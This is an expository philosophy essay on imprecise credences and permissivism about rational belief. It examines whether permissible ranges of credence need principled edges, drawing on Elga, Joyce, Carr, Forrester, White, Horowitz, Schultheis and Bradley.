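# Do Permissible Ranges of Credence Need Principled Edges?

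## Credences, credal sets and permissible ranges

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 1 in rain tomorrow is certain that it will rain, and someone with credence 0.5 is as confident that it will rain as that it won't. On the traditional theory of rational belief, a rational person has one credence in each proposition. Many philosophers think that some evidence is too thin or too conflicting to support a single number, and they use a range instead. Any range narrower than the whole scale ends somewhere, and philosophers disagree about whether there has to be an explanation of why it ends there and not a little further on.

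A common example comes from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). A stranger in the street starts pulling things out of a bag: a regular-sized tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga asks how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. He considers 54%, 91% and 18%, and it is hard to see what would make any of them right. Nobody has statistics on what strangers carry in bags like this, and no obvious symmetry splits the possibilities into equal parts. Later writers call the case Jellyfish.

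Someone who settles on 0.54 has a precise credence, which is a single number. An imprecise credence is also one state of belief, but it takes several numbers at once to represent it, such as the interval from 0.1 to 0.8 in Elga's bag example.

The interval usually summarizes a credal set (some authors say "representor"), which is a set of probability functions that together represent one person's state of belief. Each function assigns a number to every proposition the person has a view on, in a way that obeys the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the set as a committee in which each function is the opinion of one member. The person holds a judgment only if every member agrees on it. With the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, every member gives toothpaste a probability of at least 0.1, so the person thinks toothpaste is more likely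 than an event with a known chance of 1 in 20. Some members give it more than 0.5 and others less, so the person has no view on whether toothpaste is more likely than heads on a fair coin.

Having no view about which of the two is more likely is different from thinking them equally likely. If we replace the fair coin with one that has a 51% chance of heads, someone with a precise credence of 0.5 in toothpaste now thinks heads is more likely, but the committee is as divided as before.

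If *P* is the credal set and *X* a proposition, the person's credence in *X* is the set of values *p*(*X*) for all functions *p* in *P*. The edges of this credence are its greatest lower bound, called the lower envelope of *X*, and its least upper bound, called the upper envelope. When the person gets new evidence *E*, they discard the functions that assign *E* probability zero and update each of the others by the ordinary rule, *p*(*X* given *E*) = *p*(*X* and *E*) / *p*(*E*). The updated functions make up the new credal set.

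An urn example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows why the set matters as well as the interval. The urn holds 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The credence in blue runs from 0 to 2/3, and so does the credence in yellow. Taken alone, those two intervals allow blue and yellow both to have probability 2/3, which is impossible. In the credal set, any member that gives blue probability *b* gives yellow 2/3 − *b*, so every member gives "blue or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3.

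### The case for imprecise credences

Elga compares the bag with two easier cases. In one, a biased coin has come up heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, and statistical tests show no pattern in the results. Confidence in heads on the next toss should be very near 83%. The other case asks how confident one should be that the number of people born in 1984 was even. There is almost no evidence, but the answer is clearly near 50%. So a shortage of evidence doesn't by itself rule out a clear answer. The bag is harder because the evidence is unspecific, meaning that it is too thin or too conflicting to favour any one credence over nearby ones.

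More brainpower would not help, either. Give someone the same three objects to go on and all the computers and brain upgrades they could want, Elga writes, and it still seems a mistake for them to have a very precise degree of belief. That is the difference between the view at issue here and the more modest one that human minds are too coarse to tell 0.8 from 0.8000000000000001. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whom Elga quotes, held that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence, and James Joyce called imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". (Elga lays out this case in order to reject it, because he finds no acceptable rule for acting on imprecise credences.)

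Joyce's best-known argument uses a coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias, and nobody has any idea what this coin's bias is. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, calls the case Mystery Coin. A credence of 0.5 that the coin lands heads on the next toss is tempting, since there is no more reason to expect heads than tails. That reasoning seems to rely on the principle of indifference, under which a person should spread credence equally over a finite list of possibilities when nothing favours one over another. The principle has well-known problems when the possibilities form a continuum. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one centimetre. Equal credence for equal ranges of length gives probability 1/2 to a side under half a centimetre, while equal credence for equal ranges of volume gives it 1/8.

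Suppose someone applies indifference to the coin's bias anyway and spreads credence uniformly from 0 to 1. In Joyce's example of a hundred tosses, every total from 0 to 100 heads then has probability 1/101, so "fewer than 17 heads" has probability 17/101. That is 1/606 more than the 1/6 chance of rolling a one with a fair die. The person is therefore committed to thinking it a mistake, if a tiny one, to bet $100 on rolling a one rather than on fewer than 17 heads. Joyce doubts that someone with no information about the coin knows enough to make that judgment.

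A credence of 0.5 in heads on a single toss settles almost nothing about the hundred tosses, so the example is stronger than it may look. Someone certain that the coin is fair has credence 0.5 in heads and gives fewer than 17 heads a probability of around one in a trillion. Someone who thinks the coin must be either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal credence in each, also has credence 0.5 in heads but gives fewer than 17 heads a probability of 1/2. A person with precise credences has to pick one of these priors or another like them, and knowing nothing about the bias doesn't help them choose. Joyce instead admits every chance of heads that the evidence leaves open, which for this coin may be the whole interval from 0 to 1.

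Carr agrees with Joyce that the evidence may not justify 17/101, but keeps the precise credence anyway. A rational person can have a credence of 17/101 while being quite unsure whether it is the credence the evidence supports, and so also unsure whether betting on the die would be a mistake. The doubt Joyce appeals to is real, but it may be a doubt about which credence is rational, and someone with precise credences can have that doubt. This seems right as far as it goes. Joyce's example shows how much detail a precise prior contains, but he needs a further premise to conclude that having that detail is irrational. However, Carr's view doesn't settle which number to have, and Carr says that it shouldn't.

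Defenders of imprecision also disagree about how much evidence is unspecific, and Carr divides them into two camps. The larger camp holds that any evidence that doesn't settle a proposition's objective chance calls for an imprecise credence, which includes nearly all evidence outside games of chance. The other camp counts only evidence that strongly supports opposite conclusions, as in a trial where both sides have made a strong case, and evidence as scanty as in the example of the stranger's bag.

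### One attitude that is a range, or a range of attitudes

A range can also replace a single number in another way. Suppose Ann and Ben both watch the stranger and know all the same things. Ann's credence in toothpaste is 0.3, Ben's is 0.6, and neither has made a mistake. Their evidence then has a permissible range, which is the set of different credences that rationality allows on that evidence. A person who holds one of these credences need not hold the others. Ann's own credence is precisely 0.3, so she thinks toothpaste is less likely than heads on a fair coin.

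A permissible range from 0.1 to 0.8 is different from an imprecise credence from 0.1 to 0.8, even though they look the same on a number line. If the evidence requires the imprecise credence, Ann and Ben are both wrong, since each of them has picked a single number instead of the whole interval. So a function can belong to a credal set without being a credence anyone may adopt. Joyce describes the members of the set as functions the believer takes to be compatible with the evidence. Carr points out that "compatible" can't mean "rational to adopt" here, because every member is precise and Joyce's view forbids precise credences in such a case.

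Whether rationality ever leaves people like Ann and Ben a choice is a separate dispute. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude to a proposition. Permissivism is the view that some bodies of evidence allow more than one. The question has drawn a lot of attention: Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023), in *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, count over 80 papers about Permissivism since Roger White took it up. Either view can go with precise or with imprecise credences, which makes four positions. Applied to the bag, with numbers chosen only for illustration, they look like this:

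| | Uniqueness | Permissivism |
|---|---|---|
| Precise credences | Ann and Ben should both have the same number, say 0.5. | Ann may have 0.3 and Ben 0.6. |
| Imprecise credences | Ann and Ben should both have the same credal set, say 0.1 to 0.8. | Ann may have 0.1 to 0.8 and Ben 0.2 to 0.7. |

White is the natural representative of precise credences with Uniqueness. He argued against Permissivism in 2005 and later defended the principle of indifference, which gives a single number wherever it applies. Meacham represents precise credences with Permissivism. In *Impermissive Bayesianism* (2013), he models credences as real numbers and argues that four of White's arguments against Permissivism fail, which defends the position against its critics more than it makes a positive case for it. Elga also leaves room for this combination. He holds that every rationally permitted state of belief is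 precise, but notes that there could still be several such states.

Joyce's talk of "the" proper response suggests that he combines imprecise credences with Uniqueness. The remaining position, imprecise credences with Permissivism, has few declared defenders, and Carr remarks that believers in required imprecision tend not to be permissivists. Miriam Schoenfield comes closest to defending it. Carr lists her 2012 work among the defences of imprecise credences, and she takes the permissivist side in the conversation with Horowitz and Dogramaci. But the two pieces were written a decade apart, and she may not have held both views at once.

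The table omits a view open to permissivists, that Ann may have a precise credence of 0.3 about the bag while Ben has an interval. On this view, imprecise credences are allowed but never required, which contradicts both Joyce, who thinks they are sometimes required, and Elga, who thinks perfect rationality rules them out.

### Three edges

An edge is the boundary of a credal set or of a permissible range. The four positions give rise to three different ones:

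- The edge of one person's credal set. If Ann's credence in toothpaste runs from 0.1 to 0.8, why does her committee have a member at 0.8 and none at 0.81?
- The edge of the permitted precise credences. If Ann may have any single number up to 0.8, why would she be irrational at 0.81?
- The edge of the permitted credal sets. Ann's set may stop at 0.8 and Ben's at 0.7. If nobody's set may stop higher than 0.8, what is wrong with one that stops at 0.81?

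Someone who combines imprecise credences with Permissivism must consider both the edge of each person's set and the edge of the permitted sets. The permitted sets also need other kinds of limits. A credal set doesn't have to fill an interval. It can have only two members, such as 0.2 and 0.8. Carr asks why a view that permits sets of two should forbid a set of one, which is just a precise credence. Combining precise credences with Uniqueness leaves no edge, though one can fairly ask its defenders why the one permitted number is 0.5 and not 0.51.

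Only moderate permissivism gives rise to edges. It says that a body of evidence can allow several credences while forbidding others that are equally coherent, meaning that they fit the laws of probability just as well. An extreme permissivist, who allows every coherent credence, has no cutoff to defend but cannot criticize someone who is 99.9% sure that more toothpaste will come out of the stranger's bag. An edge is principled if its position is explained by something that bears on what it is rational to believe. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, the number of marbles sets the edges of the credence in blue at 0 and 2/3. Nothing about the stranger's bag obviously explains where the edges should fall.

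### Other ranges that look similar

People attach ranges to probabilities for several other reasons, and the edges of those ranges need different explanations or none.

A confidence interval is a statistician's estimate of some quantity in the world. If Elga's biased coin landed heads 4,150 times in 5,000 tosses, the usual 95% confidence interval for its rate of heads would run from about 82% to 84%. The 95% means that if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. The edges follow from the data, the formula and the choice of 95%. Choosing 99% would give a wider interval from the same tosses. Someone who has seen the tosses can still have a precise credence of 0.83 that the next toss will land heads.

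A forecast of one's later credence is a prediction about oneself. Ann's credence is 0.3 now, but she knows it will be close to 0 or close to 1 once the stranger's hand comes out of the bag. Her present credence is still precise, even though her possible later credences lie near opposite ends of the scale. If she updates by the ordinary rule, the average of those later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, equals her present 0.3.

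A wide probability distribution also differs from an imprecise credence, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who spreads credence evenly over every possible bias of the Mystery Coin has a distribution about as wide as possible, but it is still a single probability function, with a precise 0.5 for heads on the next toss. Joyce objected that even this wide distribution contains too much detail. Carr's alternative to imprecise credences similarly spreads the person's credence over claims about which credence is rational.

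Finally, a range may record only what someone has found out about a person's state of belief. Ann may have a precise credence that she can't identify by introspection, or an interviewer may have asked her about only a few bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the statistician Peter Walley thought that most models with imprecise probabilities are incomplete in this way, capturing only part of a person's dispositions to bet. In that case, the edge may lie at 0.8 only because the interviewer stopped asking questions, and a longer interview could move it without any change in what Ann believes.

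## The argument that a permissible range needs an explanation of its extent

Permissivists usually argue from examples. Two jurors hear the same evidence, one comes to think the defendant is guilty and the other doesn't, and neither seems to have reasoned badly. A single genuine example would refute Uniqueness, which is a claim about every body of evidence. This can make Permissivism look like the more modest view, and the default.

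Forrester (2023), in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, replies that the modest view has its own problem. Permissivists claim that rationality leaves people a choice in some cases and not in others, and anyone who says that some things have a feature while others lack it should be able to explain the difference. Often this is easy, as when some cars are blue and others aren't because people painted them different colours. Someone who believes that criminals can forfeit certain rights has a much harder task, because they have to say how heinous the crime must be and why the line falls there. Forrester thinks Permissivism is one of the hard cases.

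### Forrester's argument

Suppose some body of evidence permits every credence from 0.6 to 0.8 in a proposition and forbids the rest. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Something must explain why 0.8 is rational on this evidence and a very slightly higher credence isn't.
2. The only principled explanation on offer comes from subjective Bayesianism, which asks nothing of a person's credences except that they are coherent and that the person updates them by the ordinary rule. But subjective Bayesianism permits almost any credence, not just those from 0.6 to 0.8, and is implausible for that reason.
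3. Explanations that appeal to something else, such as people's different standards for weighing evidence, lead to an equally hard question about which standards are permissible.
4. Making the edge vague doesn't remove the need for an explanation, and neither does saying that nobody knows where the edge is.
5. So moderate Permissivism is false. Since extreme Permissivism is implausible, we should accept Uniqueness.

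Forrester also asks why some evidence permits more than one credence at all. If three objects from a stranger's bag permit several credences, and several thousand tosses of a biased coin permit only one, something should explain the difference. The problem also arises for belief. Someone who thinks the jurors may either believe that the defendant is guilty or suspend judgment, but may not believe that he is innocent, needs to explain why only the first two attitudes are permitted.

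Step 1 rules out brute edges, that is, edges that have no explanation. Forrester defends it only by saying that the difference "cries out for explanation" and that denying it has one is as bad as ignoring the question. That seems a fair starting point, but any theory of rationality probably rests on some claims it can't explain, so Step 1 needs a reason why the edges can't be among them.

Forrester has a sharper way of putting the problem. Permissivists often say that thin evidence doesn't contain enough information to pick out one credence. But if the permissible range runs from exactly 0.6 to exactly 0.8, the evidence has to pick out two exact points, and Forrester asks why it would contain enough information for two points but not for one. He assumes that the permissible credences form one unbroken range, but gaps would only add more edges.

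I don't think "too thin to pick one" and "good enough to rule some out" conflict in themselves.

A witness who glimpsed a suspect may be sure that he was between five and seven feet tall without being able to give his height to the inch. But she also can't say to the inch which heights she can rule out. So the sharper version works against permissivists who believe in exact edges, but against those who think the edges are vague, it depends on Forrester's separate argument that permissibility can't be vague.

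### The explanations Forrester rejects

Subjective Bayesians can explain the few limits they set. For example, they require certainty in logical truths because being certain of a proposition means holding that no evidence could ever count against it, and only logical truths warrant that. But these limits rule out too little. Someone with the same evidence as the rest of us could rationally be very confident that the moon is made of cheese, or expect the future to be unlike the past, if their initial credences were odd enough.

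Schoenfield and the philosopher Thomas Kelly both locate the choice in people's standards. Forrester interprets Schoenfield's standards as ways of balancing virtues such as simplicity and strength. Kelly suggests that people may give different weights to believing truths and to avoiding falsehoods. Given a person's standards, the evidence permits only one attitude, so there is no range to explain at that level. But not every standard can be permissible, and Forrester asks why a person may give strength a certain weight but not slightly more.

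Forrester concludes that this question is no easier than the original one, because the two have the same structure. That doesn't follow, because two questions can have the same structure when only one of them has a good answer. Moving the line would be progress if its new position had an explanation. Forrester is right that Schoenfield and Kelly still need to give an explanation, but he hasn't shown that they can't.

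The next reply is that the edge is vague. Credences around 0.8 are then borderline cases, and there is no last permissible credence to explain. Forrester answers with a principle he calls General Dominance, on which one should take a definitely permissible option over one that is only borderline permissible. A credence of 0.7 is definitely permissible in the example, so nobody should have a credence near 0.8. Such credences are therefore impermissible rather than borderline. He extends the argument to cases in which it is vague whether the evidence leaves a choice at all, and concludes that nothing is ever borderline permissible.

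This is a very strong conclusion. In *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, Forrester restricts it to notions like permission and obligation, so that it doesn't also rule out borderline cases of heaps of sand. But it still covers ethics, including questions such as how late in the evening someone may practise the drums in a block of flats. Most people would expect borderline cases there, and on Forrester's view there are none.

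General Dominance is also harder to defend for credences than it may be for actions. Forrester defends it as a way to break ties, arguing that a small consideration is enough to decide between two otherwise equally good options. But someone with a credence of 0.79 doesn't regard 0.7 as equally good, because they think 0.79 is likely to be more accurate, so there may be no tie to break.

Finally, a permissivist could say that the edge is sharp but nobody knows where it is. Forrester cites Ginger Schultheis's argument that a credence isn't rational if, for all one knows, it lies outside the range. He adds that ignorance could equally explain why there seemed to be a range. Perhaps only one credence is rational and nobody knows which, which is a simpler explanation than a range with hidden edges. Even if the edge is hidden, its position still needs an explanation.

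### Carr's challenge to required imprecision

Carr raises a similar problem for people like Joyce, who hold that unspecific evidence requires an imprecise credence. They reject any single number for the stranger's bag because nothing in the evidence favours it over nearby numbers. If they say that the right credence is instead the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, they would have to explain how two tubes of toothpaste and a jellyfish favour this interval over the one from 0.2 to 0.80001.

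Carr points out that Walley more or less conceded the problem. The edges of an interval are easy to explain if it only records what an interviewer has learned about a person's beliefs. But Walley accepted that if the interval fully describes those beliefs, his theory needs discriminations as precise as the Bayesian's. Joyce and his allies can't use the interviewer's interval to avoid the problem, because they think rationality requires imprecision, and rationality doesn't require anyone to give an interviewer incomplete information.

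An obvious reply is the permissivist one that both intervals are permissible, so nobody has to justify having one rather than the other. Carr has two objections, the first of which is that this reply gives up the reason for preferring intervals to numbers. If we can settle on one of several permissible intervals without any evidence that favours it, why can't we settle on one of several permissible numbers in the same way?

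Her other objection is that the problem of explaining a cutoff, first raised about the edge of one person's credal set, arises again for the edge of the permitted sets. Suppose that no permissible interval reaches higher than 0.8. Then there must be a reason why some intervals that stop at 0.8 are permissible but none that stop at 0.80001 are. The imprecise permissivist could avoid a cutoff by permitting every set, but that would permit precise credences too, so imprecision would no longer be required.

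Joyce's side could also say that the only permissible credence is the whole interval from 0 to 1 unless one knows the objective chances. Those endpoints don't look arbitrary. But people almost never know the chances of anything, as Carr says, so nearly all uncertain credences would run from 0 to 1, and surely we can rationally be more confident of some things than of others without knowing any chances. One might answer that we at least know that an ordinary coin doesn't have a 90% chance of heads, which narrows the interval. Carr replies that there is no definite point at which the chances we can rule out begin. (She thinks the best remaining option is to give some probability functions more weight than others, and that this turns imprecise credences into precise ones under another name.)

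Carr needs a weaker premise than Forrester does. She need only claim that people who reject 0.5 for lack of evidential support can't then accept the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 without such support, which leaves open whether every edge needs an explanation. Her challenge therefore applies to fewer defenses of imprecise credences. It doesn't address someone who allows them simply because a person needn't find toothpaste more likely than heads, less likely, or exactly as likely. But as Carr notes, that reason supports only the claim that imprecise credences are permissible, not that rationality requires them.

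### Requiring the whole range

Some defenders of Uniqueness try to reinterpret the permissivist's examples. When any credence from 0.6 to 0.8 seems reasonable, they say, the evidence really requires the one imprecise credence from 0.6 to 0.8. Forrester lists this as one reply they can make to the example of the jurors. But the same endpoints now bound a credal set that everyone must have, so Carr's question applies directly to them.

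Clinton Castro and Casey Hart argue that this strategy leads to a dilemma about which credal set a person should have before any evidence comes in. One option is to include every value strictly between 0 and 1, since nothing has ruled any of them out. But a set that wide can fail to narrow however much evidence arrives, a problem known as belief inertia. The person would then have roughly three attitudes: certainty that a proposition is true, certainty that it is false, and a single attitude to everything else.

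The other possibility is to start with a narrower set. The person can then learn from experience, but they had no evidence for putting the starting edges where they are. Those edges look as arbitrary as a single number would, and avoiding arbitrary numbers was a large part of the reason for using a set.

Castro and Hart accept that their dilemma works only against people who think either that a credence should never go beyond the evidence or that it should never be arbitrary. Someone who gives up both principles can combine Uniqueness with imprecise credences and start from a narrower set, though they will need a different reason for preferring sets to numbers. Bradley defends this combination in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* and argues that belief inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. If Bradley is right, the defender of Uniqueness can avoid the three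 attitudes, but still has to explain why everyone should start from the same set in that class.

### White's pill

White's argument from arbitrariness is about choosing among permissible attitudes, and would apply even if we could perfectly explain where the range ends. Ye (2019) restates it with a juror who has weighed the evidence and believes that Jack is guilty, but then learns that believing he is not guilty would be just as rational on the same evidence. Does the juror now have any good reason to keep the belief rather than switch?

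White illustrates the point by supposing that the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, and that the juror can either study it or take a pill that induces one of the two at random. Both methods lead to a permissible belief. If studying the evidence gives no better chance of reaching the truth than taking the pill, it is hard to see why anyone should bother to study it.

White attacked what he called "Extreme Permissivism", the view that the same evidence can permit either believing a proposition or believing its negation. He did not mean that every coherent credence is permissible. Brueckner and Bundy (2012), in *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”*, reconstruct his arguments against the view and conclude that they fail. White's pill example is in any case less troubling for someone who only permits a range of credences, and a standard measure of accuracy shows why.

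The Brier score measures how inaccurate a credence *x* is by its squared distance from the truth: (1 − *x*)² if the proposition is true and *x*² if it is false. Someone whose own credence is *a* therefore expects *x* to have an inaccuracy of

*a*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *a*)*x*² = *a*(1 − *a*) + (*x* − *a*)².

This is lowest when *x* equals *a*, so everyone expects their own credence to be the most accurate. Ann's credence in toothpaste is 0.3, so she expects a pill that moved her to Ben's 0.6 to add 0.3² = 0.09 to her inaccuracy, which gives her a reason to refuse it. Ben has an equally good reason not to move to 0.3. But neither had such a reason before forming a credence. This part of White's complaint survives, because the evidence didn't lead Ann to 0.3 rather than 0.6.

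### Horowitz's question about the value of rationality

Horowitz (2013), in *Immoderately rational*, imagines giving a little brother, as a birthday present, a treatment that scrambles his brain so that he believes what his evidence supports. It seems like a good present because it should make him better off epistemically. The underlying issue is why rationality is valuable and irrationality isn't, which the blog post *How permissive is rationality?* (2021) calls the value question. Horowitz argues that moderate permissivists can't answer it in terms of accuracy.

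Suppose again that the permissible range runs from 0.6 to 0.8, and that the giver's own credence is 0.78. By the formula above, the giver expects a brother with the irrational credence 0.81 to be worse off than themselves by 0.03² = 0.0009, and a brother with the rational credence 0.6 to be worse off by 0.18² = 0.0324, which is 36 times as much. If the treatment would move the brother from 0.81 to 0.6, the giver should hope he doesn't get it. Only a giver at exactly 0.7 expects every permissible credence to do at least as well as every impermissible one.

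A permissivist could say that people in permissive cases should always take their own credence to be in the middle of the range. Horowitz and Schultheis both object that such people would know in advance that they will often be wrong about which credences are rational. Julia Smith has proposed instead that nobody can know they are in a permissive case. In a footnote to *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, Forrester says that his argument would still hold even if one of these replies worked. He wants an explanation of the range's extent, and that extent doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it.

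Pettigrew (2022), in *What Is the Value of Rationality?*, also answers Horowitz on behalf of permissivists, and holds that people who assess credences by their epistemic utility are particularly well placed to do so. Permissivists can give at least a modest reply in terms of accuracy. If the brother's credence fell at random between 0.6 and 0.8, the giver at 0.78 would expect an added inaccuracy of about 0.01. If it fell at random outside that range, the figure would be about 0.2. So the giver can expect rational credences to be much more accurate than irrational ones on average, even though some irrational credences do better than some rational ones. Horowitz wants a tighter connection between rationality and accuracy, but a permissivist may not need one.

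### Four demands on an edge

All of these philosophers find something arbitrary in ranges, but they don't all make the same demand. There are at least four things one could ask of an edge at 0.8:

- **That it have an explanation.** Some fact that bears on rational belief puts the edge at 0.8 and not at 0.81.
- **That it have better support than its neighbours.** The evidence itself favours stopping at 0.8 over stopping at 0.81.
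- **That it be knowable.** Someone with the evidence could find out where the edge is.
- **That it be sharp.** There is an exact point at which the range stops.

An edge can meet some of these demands and not others. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is sharp and easy to find out. It also has an explanation, since a council chose it for safety, but the accident statistics probably don't favour 30 over 31.

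| Argument | What it asks of the edge, or of the person |
|---|---|
| Forrester | The edge must have an explanation, and must be sharp. It doesn't matter whether anyone can know where it is. |
| Carr | The evidence must support the edge better than its neighbours, if the edge is sharp. |
| Castro and Hart | The edges of the starting set must have support from evidence, or at least not be arbitrary. |
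| White | Nothing about the edge. A person's own attitude must have better support than the other permissible ones. |
| Horowitz | The person must know roughly where the range lies. |
| Schultheis | The person must be able to know that their credence is inside the range. |

Horowitz's argument does not depend on the permissible range having a sharp edge. Even if it is vague whether 0.8 is permissible, 0.85 may be clearly too high and 0.65 clearly permissible, and someone at 0.78 expects 0.85 to be more accurate than 0.65. So making the edges vague answers Carr and perhaps Forrester, but not Horowitz.

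A range's edges can have an explanation without having better evidential support. If the edges came from limits on permissible standards, and those limits had an explanation, that would answer Forrester, but it wouldn't answer Carr's opponents. They rejected single numbers for lack of evidential support, and a limit on standards isn't evidence about toothpaste.

### Does Uniqueness owe the same explanation?

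Forrester says that defenders of Uniqueness have no explanatory burden, because they put every case in the same class. That is right for one of his questions, which is why some evidence permits more than one credence and some doesn't. If no evidence ever does, there is no difference to explain.

The argument is wrong about the credences within a case. Suppose the evidence about the stranger's bag requires a credence of 0.62. Then it forbids 0.63, so the defender of Uniqueness also divides credences into permissible and impermissible ones, as the permissivist does. By Forrester's principle, that difference needs an explanation. He suggests that evidence might be conceptually connected to a single right response, in the way that some philosophers derive rights from the concept of a person. That could explain why exactly one credence is always permissible, but not why it is 0.62.

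Saying that one credence is rational but nobody knows which doesn't remove the need for an explanation. Forrester recommends this view as simpler than a range with hidden edges, but he also insists that a hidden edge needs an explanation, and the same reasoning must apply to a single hidden credence.

Defenders of Uniqueness have one better answer, which is that 0.62 is the credence the evidence supports most. Picking out that credence requires only a ranking of credences by support, while picking out a range also seems to require a threshold for how much support is enough. Similarly, we can find the tallest person in a room by comparing heights, but we also need a threshold to decide who counts as tall.

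But permissivists can also avoid the threshold by saying that all the credences from 0.6 to 0.8 are tied for most support. They then have to explain why support starts to fall above 0.8, which is the same kind of question as why it peaks at 0.62. In the example of the bag, an exact peak and an exact tie are both hard to believe in. The principle of indifference explains why support peaks at 0.5 when the question is whether the number of births in 1984 was odd or even, because the two possibilities are symmetrical, but the bag has no such symmetry.

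So the explanatory argument favours Uniqueness on why some cases are permissive and others aren't, but neither side has much advantage in explaining the exact numbers. Defenders of Uniqueness who require an imprecise credence have more work to do even to match their opponents on the numbers, since they must explain two endpoints rather than one precise credence.

### Permitting every coherent credence

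Extreme permissivists avoid most of this because they have no cutoff to defend and no single number such as 0.62 to explain. They can also answer Horowitz's example, since no coherent credence near 0.78 is irrational on their view. Forrester accepts that subjective Bayesians meet his demand. He objects only that their view is too permissive to believe, and says that even most permissivists are unwilling to go that far.

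Subjective Bayesians can soften this conclusion somewhat. They can say that the person who believes the moon is made of cheese is very probably wrong, and they can decline to bet or plan on that person's advice. They can also point out that people who start with different credences often come to agree as they share more evidence. But some coherent starting points never lead to agreement, and on this view the people who have them are as rational as anyone else.

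It is hard to make this position only slightly stricter. A subjective Bayesian who wants to rule out only high credence that the moon is made of cheese has to add a requirement beyond coherence, such as a limit on the initial credence anyone may give to such a hypothesis. If the limit is one in a million, someone will ask why two in a million is not permissible.

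## Whether a credence at the edge of the range can be rational

Even if a permissivist could explain exactly why a permissible range stops where it does, people with the evidence might not be able to tell where it stops. Schultheis (2016) argues in *Living on the Edge* that someone who is unsure where the edge lies can't rationally have a credence at the edge. But every credence in a permissible range is supposed to be rational, so if she is right, there are no wide permissible ranges.

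In her example, two jurors in a murder trial, Matt and Abby, have the same evidence about whether Jones is guilty, and the evidence permits any credence from 0.3 to 0.7. Matt can't work out the edges of this range to the nearest hundredth, just as he can't tell the height of a distant tree to the inch by looking at it. But he should have a rough idea of where they are. If he could learn nothing about which credences are rational by thinking carefully, there would be little point in doing so.

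### The premises

Darren Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, reconstructs the argument with a Matt who is certain that the permissible range is no wider than 0.3 to 0.7. It then goes like this:

1. Matt should be less than certain that a credence at the edge, such as 0.7, is permissible.
2. He should be certain that a central credence, such as 0.5, is permissible.
3. It is irrational to have a credence that one thinks might be impermissible when one is certain that another is permissible.
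4. So it is irrational for Matt to have a credence of 0.7.

Suppose Matt is certain that 0.5 is permissible and 90% confident that 0.7 is. He gives the other 10% to the possibility that the range stops at 0.65. If he adopts 0.7, he thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that he is being irrational, whereas he sees no such risk in adopting 0.5. Premise 3 therefore rules out 0.7, even though we assumed that the evidence permits it. The same holds if he is 99.9% confident that 0.7 is permissible, because any doubt is decisive under premise 3.

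Schultheis's own version of premise 3, which she calls Weak Rationality Dominance, is that it is irrational to have a dominated credence. One credence dominates another if, among the situations the person leaves open, it is rational in every one where the other is rational and in at least one where the other isn't. In her example, Matt has a credence of 0.3, which is at the lower edge of the range, but for all he knows the range could begin at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. A credence of 0.4 is permissible in all three situations, while 0.3 is permissible only in the first two. So 0.4 dominates 0.3, and by Schultheis's principle Matt's credence is irrational.

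### How far the range shrinks

A permissivist might give up the doubtful credences and keep the rest. If Matt can place each edge only to within 0.1, he is certain that the credences from 0.4 to 0.6 are permissible, so perhaps that was the whole range. But then 0.4 and 0.6 are the edges, and he can't locate them any more exactly than the old ones, so he is now certain only that 0.5 is permissible. Cutting the range back again leaves 0.5 as the single permissible credence, as Uniqueness requires.

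Schultheis's argument applies separately to each range that a permissivist might propose, and each fails because of doubts about its own edges. The argument may resemble the paradox in which removing one grain at a time never turns a heap into something else, but Schultheis denies that she reasons this way. She doesn't infer that 0.31 is irrational because 0.3 is. Repeating that inference would eventually rule out every credence.

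It also doesn't count against Uniqueness. If 0.5 is the only rational credence, Matt should still think only that the rational credence is somewhere around 0.5. He is unsure whether 0.5 is rational, but he is also unsure about every other credence, so moving away from 0.5 would be no safer.

Very narrow ranges survive for the same reason. If Matt can place the edges to within 0.08, cutting the range back once leaves 0.38 to 0.62, and cutting it back again leaves 0.46 to 0.54. He can't be certain that any particular credence in a range that narrow is rational, so the argument can't rule out any more credences. Schultheis accepts this but points out that permissivists usually want much wider ranges, because they hold that two jurors can rationally reach opposite conclusions. A range from 0.46 to 0.54 doesn't permit one juror to have a credence of 0.3 and another to have a credence of 0.7.

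One later reply to Schultheis is that the shrinking may stop sooner, at a stable range in which no credence is riskier than any other. With Matt's margin of 0.1, that could be the range from 0.4 to 0.6, since he was already certain that all those credences were permissible. Whether that range is stable depends on what he is unsure about. If he is unsure only about which credences the evidence supports, he can drop the ones that might lack support and then stop. But if he also has to know which credences are rational once he has dropped those, he needs to know how far his own certainty ought to reach, and he may be unsure about that too. So the reply can save part of the range only for a permissivist who distinguishes being supported by the evidence from being rational overall.

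The argument doesn't affect extreme permissivists, who have no edges to be unsure about, or someone who thinks the evidence permits exactly two credences, 0.3 and 0.7. Schultheis thinks that the second person needs to explain why permissible credences never form a range, and that nobody has explained this.

### Certainty about the edge and the centre

Bradley is inclined towards Uniqueness, but he thinks this argument for it fails. Matt's problem arises only because he is certain about the centre of the range and uncertain about its edges. Bradley recommends that Matt be either uncertain or certain about both.

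Bradley prefers the option of uncertainty, which means rejecting premise 2. A person who updates by the ordinary rule can never lose a credence of 1, whatever the evidence. But Matt could surely discover that he has misjudged what the evidence supports. He might learn, for example, that he has taken a drug that disrupts simple reasoning in a way nobody can detect from the inside. Bradley thinks that even an infallible oracle couldn't make Matt certain that 0.5 is permissible, because Matt couldn't rule out that the voice from the sky belonged to a demon.

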